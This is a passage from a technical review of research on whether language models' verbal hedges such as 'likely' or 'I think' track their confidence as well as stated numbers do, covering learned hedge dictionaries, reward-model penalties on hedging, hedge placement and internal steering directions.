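Those models date from 2024, but newer ones also read the words much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what chance each of eleven expressions stands for. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people had in 20 earlier studies. They gave most of them somewhat higher values, and the largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. (Other collections of human readings put "possible" at 42% or 46%, so the size of this difference depends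 on the collection.)

The models also treated "likely" and "unlikely" more symmetrically than people did. If the two words were exact opposites, their average values would add up to 100%. They added up to about 96% for the models and 85% for people.

Petridis and colleagues also tested the consistency of each model's readings by having the model put a random number into words and then, in a separate query, turn those words back into a number. Most models were consistent, but a few did no better than chance.

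If recent models have trouble with hedges, it is therefore unlikely to be because they don't know what hedges mean to people. A model can interpret "likely" as 70% when someone else uses it and still use the word for its own answers that are right half the time.

### Learning the dictionary from right and wrong answers

The main contribution of *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* is VOCAL, a method that builds a dictionary from a model's own use of the words. The researchers gave each model a list of markers to work into its answers and recorded which answers were right. VOCAL treats an answer's confidence as the average value of its markers, *c̄*, and finds the values that minimise the logarithmic loss:

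$$\text{loss} = -z\log \bar{c} - (1-z)\log(1-\bar{c}),$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose each answer has only one marker, and "probably" appears in *n* answers, *k* of which are right. If *c* is the value of "probably", the total loss for those answers is −*k* log *c* − (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *c*). This is smallest at *c* = *k*/*n*, the share of those answers that are right. VOCAL extends this to answers with several markers.

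Rare markers have too few answers for a reliable estimate, so VOCAL also adds a small penalty when similar markers have different values. It measures similarity by shared trigrams, which for one-word markers are presumably three-letter sequences. These are a poor guide to meaning. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct trigrams, but "likely" and "probable" share none, so the penalty would pull "likely" towards "unlikely" rather than "probable".

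Even so, the learned dictionary usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than the human one did. With human values, GPT-4o's markers had an AUROC of 0.41 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which is worse than chance. VOCAL raised this to about 0.6. When each answer has one marker, AUROC depends only on how the markers are ranked, so most of this gain probably came from reranking them.

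The gains varied. On a harder set of arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached an AUROC of 0.715 with VOCAL, compared with 0.567 for a measure based on token probabilities. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's markers reached an AUROC of only 0.573. Dictionaries learned from one model also worked for others on science questions, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72, so the models' vocabularies have something in common.

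Relabelling can greatly reduce calibration error without changing a model's answers. With VOCAL, GPT-4o's average ECE across three question sets was 0.131. It fell to 0.028 after isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an estimate of the accuracy at that level and never reverses the scores' order. The same correction also greatly reduced the ECE of token-based scores, to about 0.040, so a low ECE after correction is not unique to verbal hedges.

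GPT-4o's values in the published comparison with people, which put "very likely" at only 0.355 for the model, may not be probabilities. The comparison also puts "likely" at 0.000 for GPT-4o and 0.655 for people. If 0.000 were a probability, GPT-4o could never have been right when "likely" was its only marker, because a single right answer would make the loss infinite. All eleven of GPT-4o's values are also multiples of 1/31, running from exactly 0 to exactly 1. One would expect this pattern if the researchers had stretched a narrower set of rounded values to fill the whole scale, as they did with their scores before calculating ECE.

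The values therefore probably show the order and spacing of the markers, not how often GPT-4o was right. The order is still surprising, because "very likely" ranks below "I think", which people consider much weaker. GPT-4o may have kept "likely" and "very likely" for questions it found hard. In the experiment by Belem and colleagues, it interpreted such words much as people do, so it seems to differ from people in how it uses them.

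### Does a model have a consistent vocabulary of its own?

GPT-3 learned to use names such as "sam" and "matt" for levels of confidence, so a word can convey confidence even if that is not its ordinary meaning. A model might likewise use hedges consistently but not with their ordinary meanings.

Liu and Cohan tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets. They call the average intrinsic confidence behind a marker its marker internal confidence (MIC). If *S* sentences contain marker *E*,

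$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \,\ni\, E} \text{conf}(s),$$

where conf(*s*) is the model's intrinsic confidence in sentence *s*. This is faithful calibration with the model's own dictionary in place of a human one, so correctness plays no part.

They then used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. If "probably" averages 0.7 and the model's confidence in a new sentence containing it is 0.9, the error is 0.2. The table gives the average error for new questions from the same dataset and from other datasets. The last column is the standard deviation of the markers' values within a dataset, divided by their mean.

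| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Spread of marker values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The dictionaries worked fairly well within a dataset. Some error was unavoidable because they give each marker one value, which cannot match every sentence the marker appears in. On a different dataset, the error for GPT-5 more than doubled, so its markers did not express the same confidence across different kinds of questions.

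Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, but partly because its markers hardly differed in value. If their average value were 0.9, a spread of 0.08 would mean a standard deviation of only 0.07. If a model used every marker with the same confidence, the markers' meanings would be perfectly stable, but readers couldn't use them to distinguish its more confident answers from its less confident ones.

A model could still be useful if its markers kept the same order from one dataset to another while their values changed. For most models, however, much of the apparent stability in this order came from counting the absence of a hedge as a marker. Excluding it lowered Qwen3-32B's rank correlation between datasets from 0.88 to 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

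One stable entry can have a large effect on a short list. Suppose that having no hedge ranks first in two datasets and all the other markers are in random order. With *n* entries in total, the expected rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{n-2}{n+1} = \frac{3}{n+1}.$$

For three hedges and the no-hedge entry, this is 0.6, even though the hedges are in random order. Qwen3-32B's original 0.88 therefore reflects whether it hedged much more than which hedge it chose.

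Liu and Cohan told models in a prompt that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, an instruction that earlier work had found to make hedges more faithful for human readers. In all four models they tested, the values of the model's own hedges moved closer together, making the hedges less distinct from one another. For Llama-3.1-8B, the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

### Dictionaries based on accuracy

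*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* reports a similar experiment with factual calibration. Liu and colleagues assigned each marker a value equal to the model's accuracy on the answers where it used that marker, then tested those values on new questions. They covered seven models and seven datasets, and also asked the models for numerical confidence. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) in percent.

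| Model | Markers, dictionary from same dataset | Markers, dictionary from another dataset | Numbers as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6 | 24.8 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Average of all seven | 8.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 |

Markers had about half the calibration error of numbers on average when the dictionary came from the same dataset. When it came from another dataset, markers were about one point worse than numbers on average across six of the seven models. GPT-4o's numbers were better calibrated than its markers with both dictionaries.

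The first comparison favors the markers because the researchers adjusted the markers' values to match the model's accuracy but took the numbers at face value. They could have adjusted the numbers too, so that "90%" counted as 0.7 if 70% of the answers given that number were right. That would show whether the markers carried as much information as the numbers or had only benefited from the adjustment.

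A low ECE is also easy to get with a dictionary of this kind. If a model chose its markers at random, each marker's value would be close to the model's overall accuracy, so the model would in effect state the same confidence every time. The real markers were somewhat better than random ones, but their values were close together. Only four of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a common marker with an accuracy below 10%.

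The order of the markers also varied between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21. More capable models had more stable rankings, with a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and stability. The problem may shrink as models improve, but the data come from only seven models.

### How much of the gap could come from the dictionary

A hedge could seem several points worse calibrated than a number, as measured by ECE, only because the researcher's dictionary assigned the wrong probabilities to the words. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, replacing a dictionary from another dataset with one from the same dataset reduced the average ECE from 17.7 to 8.2 percent, although the answers stayed the same. A dictionary based on human usage could distort the result even more if the model uses the words in an unusual way.

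AUROC is less sensitive to the choice of values, but the GSM8K result for GPT-4o shows that putting them in the wrong order can still hide useful information. In a fair comparison of hedges and numbers, researchers would learn the values of both from one set of answers, test them on another, and report AUROC as well as ECE.

Assigning a probability to each marker doesn't help if the markers don't separate right answers from wrong ones. In the few-shot experiment by Zhou and colleagues, for example, GPT-3's answers were about equally accurate with and without certainty markers.

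A hedge can also stand for different probabilities on different tasks. Suppose a model's answers with "probably" are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on hard ones, and the two tasks are equally common. Any single value assigned to "probably" will be off by at least 20 points on average. The best single value for the Brier score is 70%, which still adds 0.04 to the score compared with using the correct value for each task. If the researcher pools the two tasks before calculating ECE, "probably" at 70% looks perfectly calibrated, although it is 20 points off on each task.

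If answers marked with one hedge are more accurate than those marked with another on one task but less accurate on a second, no fixed table of probabilities can rank the two hedges correctly on both. The accuracy of answers given with "90%" can also vary between tasks. Because "90%" has a fixed meaning, that variation is clearly the model's error, whereas variation with "probably" could be a change in what the word stands for.

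A separate table for each task would solve this, but it would require graded answers from every task and a way to tell which task a new question belongs to. In the accuracy-based experiment, markers' values had an average correlation of 0.76 with the model's accuracy on each dataset, so the same word generally stood for a higher probability on easier questions. People adjust for context in a similar way when they take "probable" snow to be more likely in December than in October. But a reader could only make that adjustment for a model by knowing how hard the questions are for it, which is part of what the hedge was supposed to convey.

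## Why might hedges be harder to learn than numbers?

GPT-3 learned to use names such as "sam" for levels of confidence, so if hedges are harder to learn than numbers, it is probably not just because they are words. Hedges could also be harder to learn because they have many other uses in training text, because people may dislike reading them, or because they often come before the answer instead of after it.

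### Hedges have other uses in training text

A language model first learns from human writing, in which people say "I think" for many reasons. Suppose that out of 100 answers, people hedge the 20 they doubt and, to be polite, 20 of the 80 they are sure of. They are then sure of half the answers they hedge. A model that learned to hedge as they do would use "I think" both to express doubt and to be polite.

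Zhou and colleagues looked for such habits after finding that GPT-3 did worse when they began its answer with a certainty marker, as in "What is the capital of France? I'm certain it's...", than when they began it with a hedge. On TriviaQA, it was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". To find out why, they counted phrases on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, using the copy in the Pile, a public collection of training text. The table gives uses per million words.

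| Phrase | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| All seven certainty markers | 280 | 104 |
| "I know" | 245 | 69 |
| "I'm sure" | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| "It must be" | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| All five hedges | 222 | 436 |
| "I think" | 162 | 303 |
| "It could be" | 12.3 | 28.3 |

Certainty markers were more than twice as common in questions as in answers, and hedges were about twice as common in answers as in questions. GPT-3 may therefore have learned to associate certainty with people who need help and hedging with people who provide it.

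For certainty markers, though, nearly all of the difference comes from "I know". Without it, the rate is about 34 in questions and 35 in answers. Someone asking for help may write "I know how to open the file, but...", which is weak evidence of how people use "I'm sure" or "undoubtedly". The pattern for hedges is more robust, because the four hedges other than "I think" are still about twice as common in answers.

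Zhou and colleagues also classified samples by hand, apparently 100 for each of two phrases, because counts can't show what people meant. In questions, people used "I'm sure" 34 times to admit ignorance or establish membership of a group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and 22 times to narrow down a problem. In answers, they used "I think" 25 times to politely give an instruction or correction, as in "I think you meant to write...". So people used at least a quarter of these hedges for something other than reporting doubt.

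More recent models also seem to pick up habits from text. Ulmer and colleagues compared how often epistemic markers appear in several public text collections with how often six commercial models used them. The rank correlations were 0.33 to 0.53 for these markers and 0.06 to 0.47 for percentages, so written habits may influence words somewhat more than numbers. But these correlations measure only how often a model uses each phrase, and a model could use "I think" as often as people do while still attaching it to the answers that warrant it.

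The strongest objection is that people use numbers loosely too. Zhou and colleagues examined 100 uses of "100%" in the Pile outside computer code, half from questions and half from answers. Only three expressed complete certainty. Another 44 came with a negation, and half of those expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Percentages in the Pile also cluster at round values and at familiar ones, such as the 95% in "95% confidence interval". If loose use in training text were enough to prevent calibration, numbers should be hard to learn as well.

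The difficulty may depend on how people use an expression in the position where the model has to write it. People often start an answer with "I think" but rarely end one with "Confidence: 63%", so a model may have less to unlearn when it is trained to add the number. The results with arbitrary names give this explanation little support, because ordinary confidence labels did almost as well as the arbitrary names, although none of those labels was a hedge in a sentence.

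An experiment could isolate this cause by teaching a model to express confidence with "I think", an invented phrase and a percentage, using the same examples and the same position in the sentence. If habits from pretraining are the problem, the model should learn the invented phrase faster than "I think", and the difference should shrink with more training. Another version, which would take more compute, would train two small models from scratch, one of them on text with the polite hedges removed.

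### Preference training may penalize hedging

After learning from text, most commercial models are trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose the unhedged answer, the language model can learn to leave out hedges.

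Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found signs of this at several stages of training. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, models without preference training used more hedges than certainty markers, and models with it did the opposite. They also used an open reward model to score questions about capital cities, each followed by only the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those with certainty markers 0.82, and those with hedges −1.86.

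Reward models usually learn these scores from a formula in which the probability that people prefer response *A* to response *B* is

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}},$$

where *R* is a response's score. A gap of 5.89 between plain openings and hedges would mean that people prefer the plain version more than 99% of the time. The human judgments behind the reward model were much milder. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the responses that people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Certainty markers were also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so people were not rewarding displays of confidence. Nor do these counts hold correctness fixed, so people may have rejected some hedged answers because they were wrong.

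Preference training can't explain any difficulty the model had placing hedges in the original few-shot experiment. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues used the davinci version of GPT-3, which the 2024 paper lists as a base model, meaning it was trained on text but not on human preferences.

#### Low numbers also lose reward

Preference training could create a gap between hedges and numbers only if it affected them differently. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested its effect on numbers by adding a confidence score from 0 to 10 to the end of a response. They gave reward models the same response with a low score (0 to 3) and with a high one (7 to 10). The reward models consistently assigned a higher reward to the version with the high score, even when people had rejected the response.

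The language models also became more overconfident after preference training. Their stated scores clustered near the top of the scale, and calibration got worse. But the ordinary version of this training did not prompt the models for confidence scores, so the reward model could rarely penalize low ones directly. The overconfidence may have spread from another change, such as a more assured tone.

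Preference training could harm the calibration of hedges more than that of numbers, because it can act on hedges directly but on numbers mostly indirectly. Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data generally contain no confidence scores, whereas ordinary conversation is full of hedges.

Researchers also disagree about whether preference training worsens the calibration of stated numbers at all. According to Ulmer and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found that stated numbers became better calibrated after preference training, while token probabilities became worse calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that comparisons between these two kinds of confidence can give different results depending on the measurement, even for the same answers.

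#### Newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on both hedges and confidence labels. In the hedge test, they compared wrong answers with correct ones beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". The first column of figures shows how many percentage points less often each model chose the correct answer when that answer was hedged.

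The label test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label the reward model preferred. A good reward model should prefer "high" more when it can tell the answer is correct. The last column shows the correlation between the preferred label and whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first.

| Reward model | Penalty for the hedge, in points | Correlation for labels |
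|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.35 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 0.07 |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 0.00 |

When given complete answers, the DeBERTa model from the 2024 study scored the plain version of a correct answer higher than the hedged version between 49% and 79% of the time, depending on the questions and on whether it had ranked the answer correctly. This is a much weaker preference than the scores for sentence openings implied.

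On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the strongest model, Skywork-Llama-8B, preferred the plain version of a correct answer over the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% when it had not. This preference hardly depended on whether the ranking was correct, but the model's choice of label did to some extent. This is the best sign that hedges are penalized more indiscriminately than low confidence stated in a slot. The evidence is weak, though, because the test used only one rather strong hedge, and on one of the four datasets the AllenAI model's preferences about hedging did depend on its ranking.

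#### Fewer hedges or worse ones

A penalty on hedging can make a model hedge less without making it worse at choosing which answers to hedge. Suppose that before preference training a model hedges 60% of its doubtful answers and 20% of its confident ones. If training divides the odds of hedging by ten for both kinds of answer, the model will hedge 13% of the doubtful answers and 2.4% of the confident ones. The remaining hedges are at least as good a sign of doubt as before, but most doubtful answers now have no hedge.

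A uniform penalty is therefore a better explanation for why models rarely hedge than for why they would misplace their hedges. It also fits the earlier finding that simply instructing models to hedge made their hedges much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The ability to hedge appropriately seems to survive preference training to some degree.

Correcting the penalty is easier for numbers because a program can remove a number without changing the answer. One of the methods proposed by Leng and colleagues does this. It scores the response without its stated confidence *s*, subtracts a running average of recent scores, and calculates a new reward:

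$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5),$$

where *r̂* is the score without the confidence, Δ is the average and *s* runs from 0 to 1. A response one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. However, the reward changes in a straight line with *s*, so the best choice is always 0% or 100%. Unlike the Brier penalty, it doesn't favor an honest 60%.

A hedge is harder to remove because it is part of the sentence. Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model. They averaged the difference between its internal representations of hedged and plain answers to find a direction *p* associated with hedging, then removed that direction from each representation *h*:

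$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

This reduced the penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points without lowering average accuracy on a general test of reward models. Afterwards, the reward models tended to prefer plain versions of answers they had ranked correctly and hedged versions of answers they had not ranked correctly.

Developers can also change the rewards or the preference data. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, penalizes excessive hedging. Each hedge beyond an allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra uses of words such as "possibly" reduce it by 39%. The honesty guidelines in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) are instead based on whether a response's confidence fits its correctness.

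Fein and colleagues did not train language models with their edited reward models, but doing so would be a good test of whether the penalty causes the gap. Researchers could train the same base model once with the original reward model and once with the edited one, then compare the two resulting models' hedges and stated numbers on the same questions. If the penalty is the cause, the model trained with the edited one should hedge better, while its numbers should change less.

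### A hedge often comes before the answer

A model writes from left to right, so a number after the answer can reflect what the answer turned out to be, but a hedge at the start of the sentence can do so only if the model has already worked out what it will say. Finlay and colleagues point out that confidence before answering is the chance that the model will solve the question, while confidence afterwards is the chance that this particular answer is right. They therefore train the number stated before the answer on the share of several attempts that succeed, and the number stated after it on whether that one attempt was correct.

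Suppose a model gets 60% of a certain kind of question right. Once it has written an answer, it can tell whether that answer has a 90% or a 30% chance of being right, and each case occurs half the time. Before answering, it can do no better than state 60% every time, for an expected Brier score of 0.24. Stating 90% or 30% after answering lowers the expected score to 0.15.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of position by asking models for a probability before and after they answered. The later numbers were usually better, though often only modestly. The largest improvement was in mathematics, where the average AUROC of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.61 to 0.77. But on logic questions, the two models' earlier numbers ranked their answers better. Position can therefore matter even when models express their confidence only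 in numbers.

Evidence from inside models supports this. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered the internal state of Gemma 3 27B to raise or lower its stated confidence. The change worked at the last word of the answer and just after it, but not just before the answer began. The model seems to gather information about its confidence from the answer itself, so an opening hedge would come too early to use that information. However, the experiments tested confidence labels and numbers, not hedges in prose.

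Learning to signal uncertainty early may also require a bigger change to the model. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compares training a model to state its confidence at the end with training it to write a special uncertainty marker during its reasoning. Training with the marker appeared to change the model's processing more deeply.

#### The placement test

In their few-shot experiment, Zhou and colleagues put a hedge or an expression of certainty either before or after the answer, as in "I think it's Paris" and "Paris. I think". GPT-3 was right 63% of the time with the phrase first and 80% with it last. Putting the phrase first lowered accuracy more for hedges (to 59%) than for expressions of certainty (to 67%).

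A hedge written before the answer commits the model to sounding unsure, and it can also change which answer follows. Suppose that among people asked for the capital of Australia, 70% would say Canberra and 30% Sydney, and that 20% of those who say Canberra and 60% of those who say Sydney would begin with "I think it's". Of every 100 people, 14 would hedge Canberra and 18 would hedge Sydney. A model that had learned this pattern would have a 70% chance of answering Canberra before it wrote anything, but only a 44% chance after writing "I think it's".

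This alone can't explain a fall from 80% to 63%, assuming the 63% includes answers with and without the phrase. An early hedge that matches the model's uncertainty separates answers into more and less accurate groups without lowering overall accuracy. In the example, answers without a hedge would be right 82% of the time, so overall accuracy would still be 70%. GPT-3's overall accuracy fell, so the prompt must have disrupted its answers in some other way.

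Part of the loss could also come from the scoring. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it appeared within the first ten tokens. If they did the same here, a long opening such as "I would need to double check but maybe it's" could use up those ten tokens before GPT-3 reached the answer.

The placement test also doesn't show that early hedges are less well calibrated, because it reports accuracy, not how well the hedges matched the model's confidence. The near-chance F1 scores appear to come from phrases placed after the answer, so early placement can't explain them.

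#### Early hedges that worked

The strongest evidence against the position explanation comes from a fine-tuning experiment in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, by Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025). They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and gave every answer a hedge, from "impossible" to "certain", that matched how consistently the model's other answers agreed with it. In one version, another model worked the hedge into the sentence, often at the start. In the other, the hedge followed the answer as a separate sentence, such as "It is very likely."

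The table shows faithfulness (cMFG) on other PopQA questions, where a model that never hedges scores 0.5.

| Model | Original, asked to express uncertainty | Hedge within the sentence | Hedge after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Every model did better with the hedge inside the sentence, the opposite of what the position explanation predicts. Eikema and colleagues suggest that these hedges were easier to learn because they sounded more natural. Accuracy also fell much less than in the placement test, by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points for the largest model across three sets of questions.

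One printed example suggests how an early hedge can still fit the answer. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model wrote, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Once it had written "unlikely", it could keep the hedge faithful by choosing a name it would rarely give. The hedge influences the answer, as in the Canberra example, but the model has learned to make the two match. The example concerns faithful calibration, so it doesn't show that early hedges predict correctness as well as later ones.

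These results also weaken the argument from training text. The models presumably began with ordinary human habits of hedging, and fine-tuning on several thousand questions overrode many of them. Those habits may therefore be harder to overcome with a short prompt than with longer training.

To test position fairly, researchers could teach the same model four formats with the same examples: a hedge before the answer, a hedge after it, a number before it and a number after it. If position is the whole explanation, hedges and numbers should do equally well in the same place. They could then let the model write a private draft before the hedged sentence. If early hedges improved, the model had probably lacked information about its answer when it hedged without a draft. Models that reason before they reply already have something like this draft, so position may matter less for them.

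### Which causes have support?

The strongest evidence is that reward models penalize hedges and that preference training makes models hedge less. It is still conjecture that this training also makes models worse at choosing which answers to hedge, or that it harms hedges more than numbers. Confidence stated after an answer is usually better informed, but the fine-tuning results suggest that models can learn to hedge faithfully before answering.

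Neither cause explains the 2023 result, because the model had no preference training and the phrases apparently came after the answers. The phrases' earlier uses in training text could have contributed, but the evidence for that is mainly phrase counts. Flaws in the experiment's design might be enough to explain its low scores.

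## Do hedges draw on the same internal uncertainty as numbers?

A model that states well-calibrated probabilities but hedges in the wrong places might have one internal estimate of its uncertainty and be worse at expressing it in words than in numbers. Or it might have separate processes for judging whether it is right and for deciding how sure to sound. These two explanations lead to different predictions.

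| | One shared estimate | Separate processes |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to state calibrated numbers | Hedges improve too, or need only a few examples | Hedges stay as they were |
| Comparing individual answers | Low numbers and hedges go with the same answers | They often go with different answers |
| Altering the internal state behind the numbers | Hedges change too | Hedges don't change |

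Even if hedges and numbers draw on the same internal estimate, training a model to state calibrated numbers may not improve its hedges. This training seems to change mostly the last stages of processing, which turn a confidence signal into a number, and the model may not use those stages when it produces a hedge. The model would also have to learn which phrase goes with which level of confidence, and most models don't rank their own hedges consistently across datasets.

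Accuracy and calibration scores can't settle the question. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to hedge, its hedges and its stated numbers both had an AUROC of 81% on SimpleQA, but on NQ-Open the hedges had 60% and the numbers 74%. The equal scores on SimpleQA don't show that the two agree, because hedges and numbers could each express low confidence on different wrong answers. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3's hedged answers had higher average entropy, but this could happen whether hedges and numbers draw on the same uncertainty or come from separate processes that both respond to obscure questions. Researchers have therefore looked inside the models.

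### A direction for sounding unsure

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of change in those numbers. Researchers can steer the model by adding this pattern while it is running, then see how its output changes.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction that controls how much doubt a model expresses. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B trivia questions, with an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and had a larger model score how unsure each answer sounded. They then took the questions with the most and least uncertain-sounding answers and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's:

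$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{unsure}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{unsure}}} \mathbf{h}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{sure}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{sure}}} \mathbf{h}(x).$$

Here **h**(*x*) is the activation at the last token of question *x*, before the model starts its answer. Ji and colleagues computed a separate direction for each layer and scaled it to length 1. From the middle layers on, three question sets gave similar directions.

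Adding the direction made all three models sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound more sure. A direction found on TriviaQA also worked on NQ-Open and PopQA. The effect on Llama-3.1-8B remained when the researchers instead chose the two groups by how closely answers resembled phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but...".

The direction may have more to do with refusing to answer than with hedging. The scoring model gave refusals the maximum uncertainty of 1, while a sample answer in its instructions containing "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scored only 0.4. Ji and colleagues built the unsure group for their later experiments from answers scoring at least 0.9, so it probably consisted mostly of refusals. The two groups also contained different questions, so the direction could partly reflect how obscure the subjects were.

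### How well the wording tracks sampled uncertainty

Ji and colleagues compared how unsure a model's answers sounded to their semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated the entropy across the groups. The table shows how semantic entropy correlates with the uncertainty expressed in words.

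| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The low figures for PopQA are partly an artifact of refusals. A model that says "I don't know" ten times sounds as unsure as possible, but its semantic entropy is zero because the ten responses agree. This happened on 31% of PopQA questions and only 1.4% of TriviaQA questions. Refusals probably don't fully explain the low figures, though, because Mistral-7B refused only 15% of PopQA questions and its correlation was still 0.15.

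Separate processes could produce a moderate correlation, but so could a shared estimate that the model reports badly in words. Ji and colleagues also found that the two measures together predicted wrong answers better than either alone. Across the nine combinations of the three smaller models and three datasets, AUROC averaged 67% for each measure and 72% for both together, which suggests that they carry partly different information. But the researchers counted refusals as not wrong, so the wording could have helped only by identifying questions that the model tends to refuse.

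### What changes when the model is pushed

Making every answer sound equally less sure would leave their ranking unchanged, so the hedges would be no more informative. Ji and colleagues therefore set the strength of the push separately for each question:

$$\alpha(x) = \min\bigl(\alpha_{\max},\ \max(0,\ \text{SU}(x) - \text{VU}(x))\bigr),$$

where SU is semantic entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1 and VU is how unsure the answer sounds. The method pushes the model only when its answers vary more than its wording suggests.

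The next table shows the results in percent, averaged over the three question sets. Before steering, nearly all wrong answers sounded confident.

| Model | Confident wrong answers, before | Confident wrong answers, after | Hedged wrong answers, after | Refusals, before | Refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 | 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 21.2 |
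| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 10.1 |

Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average, while correct answers fell by one or two percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, about two-thirds of the drop in confident wrong answers came from giving fewer wrong answers, mostly because the models refused more often, and only a third came from hedging the remaining wrong answers. For the other two models, hedging accounted for more than half of the drop.

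The average correlation between wording and semantic entropy also rose, from 0.34 to 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the information about which answers to doubt came from the ten samples, so a direction that affected only the model's tone could have produced the same improvement. The result therefore doesn't show that the direction contains an estimate of uncertainty.

Some of the effect came simply from disturbing the model. When Ji and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B in random directions, confident wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the real direction. The gap between random and real directions was much larger on NQ-Open, where the rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random directions and to 26.2% with the real one.

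Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction governs verbal uncertainty. The steering results show that one direction is enough to change how much uncertainty a model expresses, but the model could normally use several. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) found two perpendicular components of assertive language in Llama 3.2 models, and steering along the two had different effects.

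### How a model arrives at a stated number

Studies of stated confidence have mostly examined numbers and confidence labels. Kumaran and colleagues asked whether Gemma 3 27B evaluates an answer automatically or only when asked for a rating. They showed the model a question and its own earlier answer, followed by a request for a rating. The request came after the line break that followed the answer, so it could not affect Gemma's activations at that line break.

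The researchers copied those activations from an answer with low stated confidence to one with high stated confidence. This lowered Gemma's stated confidence in the second answer, although the text was unchanged. Copying in the other direction raised its stated confidence.

They also blocked information from reaching the point where Gemma states its confidence. Blocking information coming from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, but blocking information coming from the line break just after the answer changed up to 21%. Gemma therefore seems to store an evaluation at that line break and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

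This evaluation was more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

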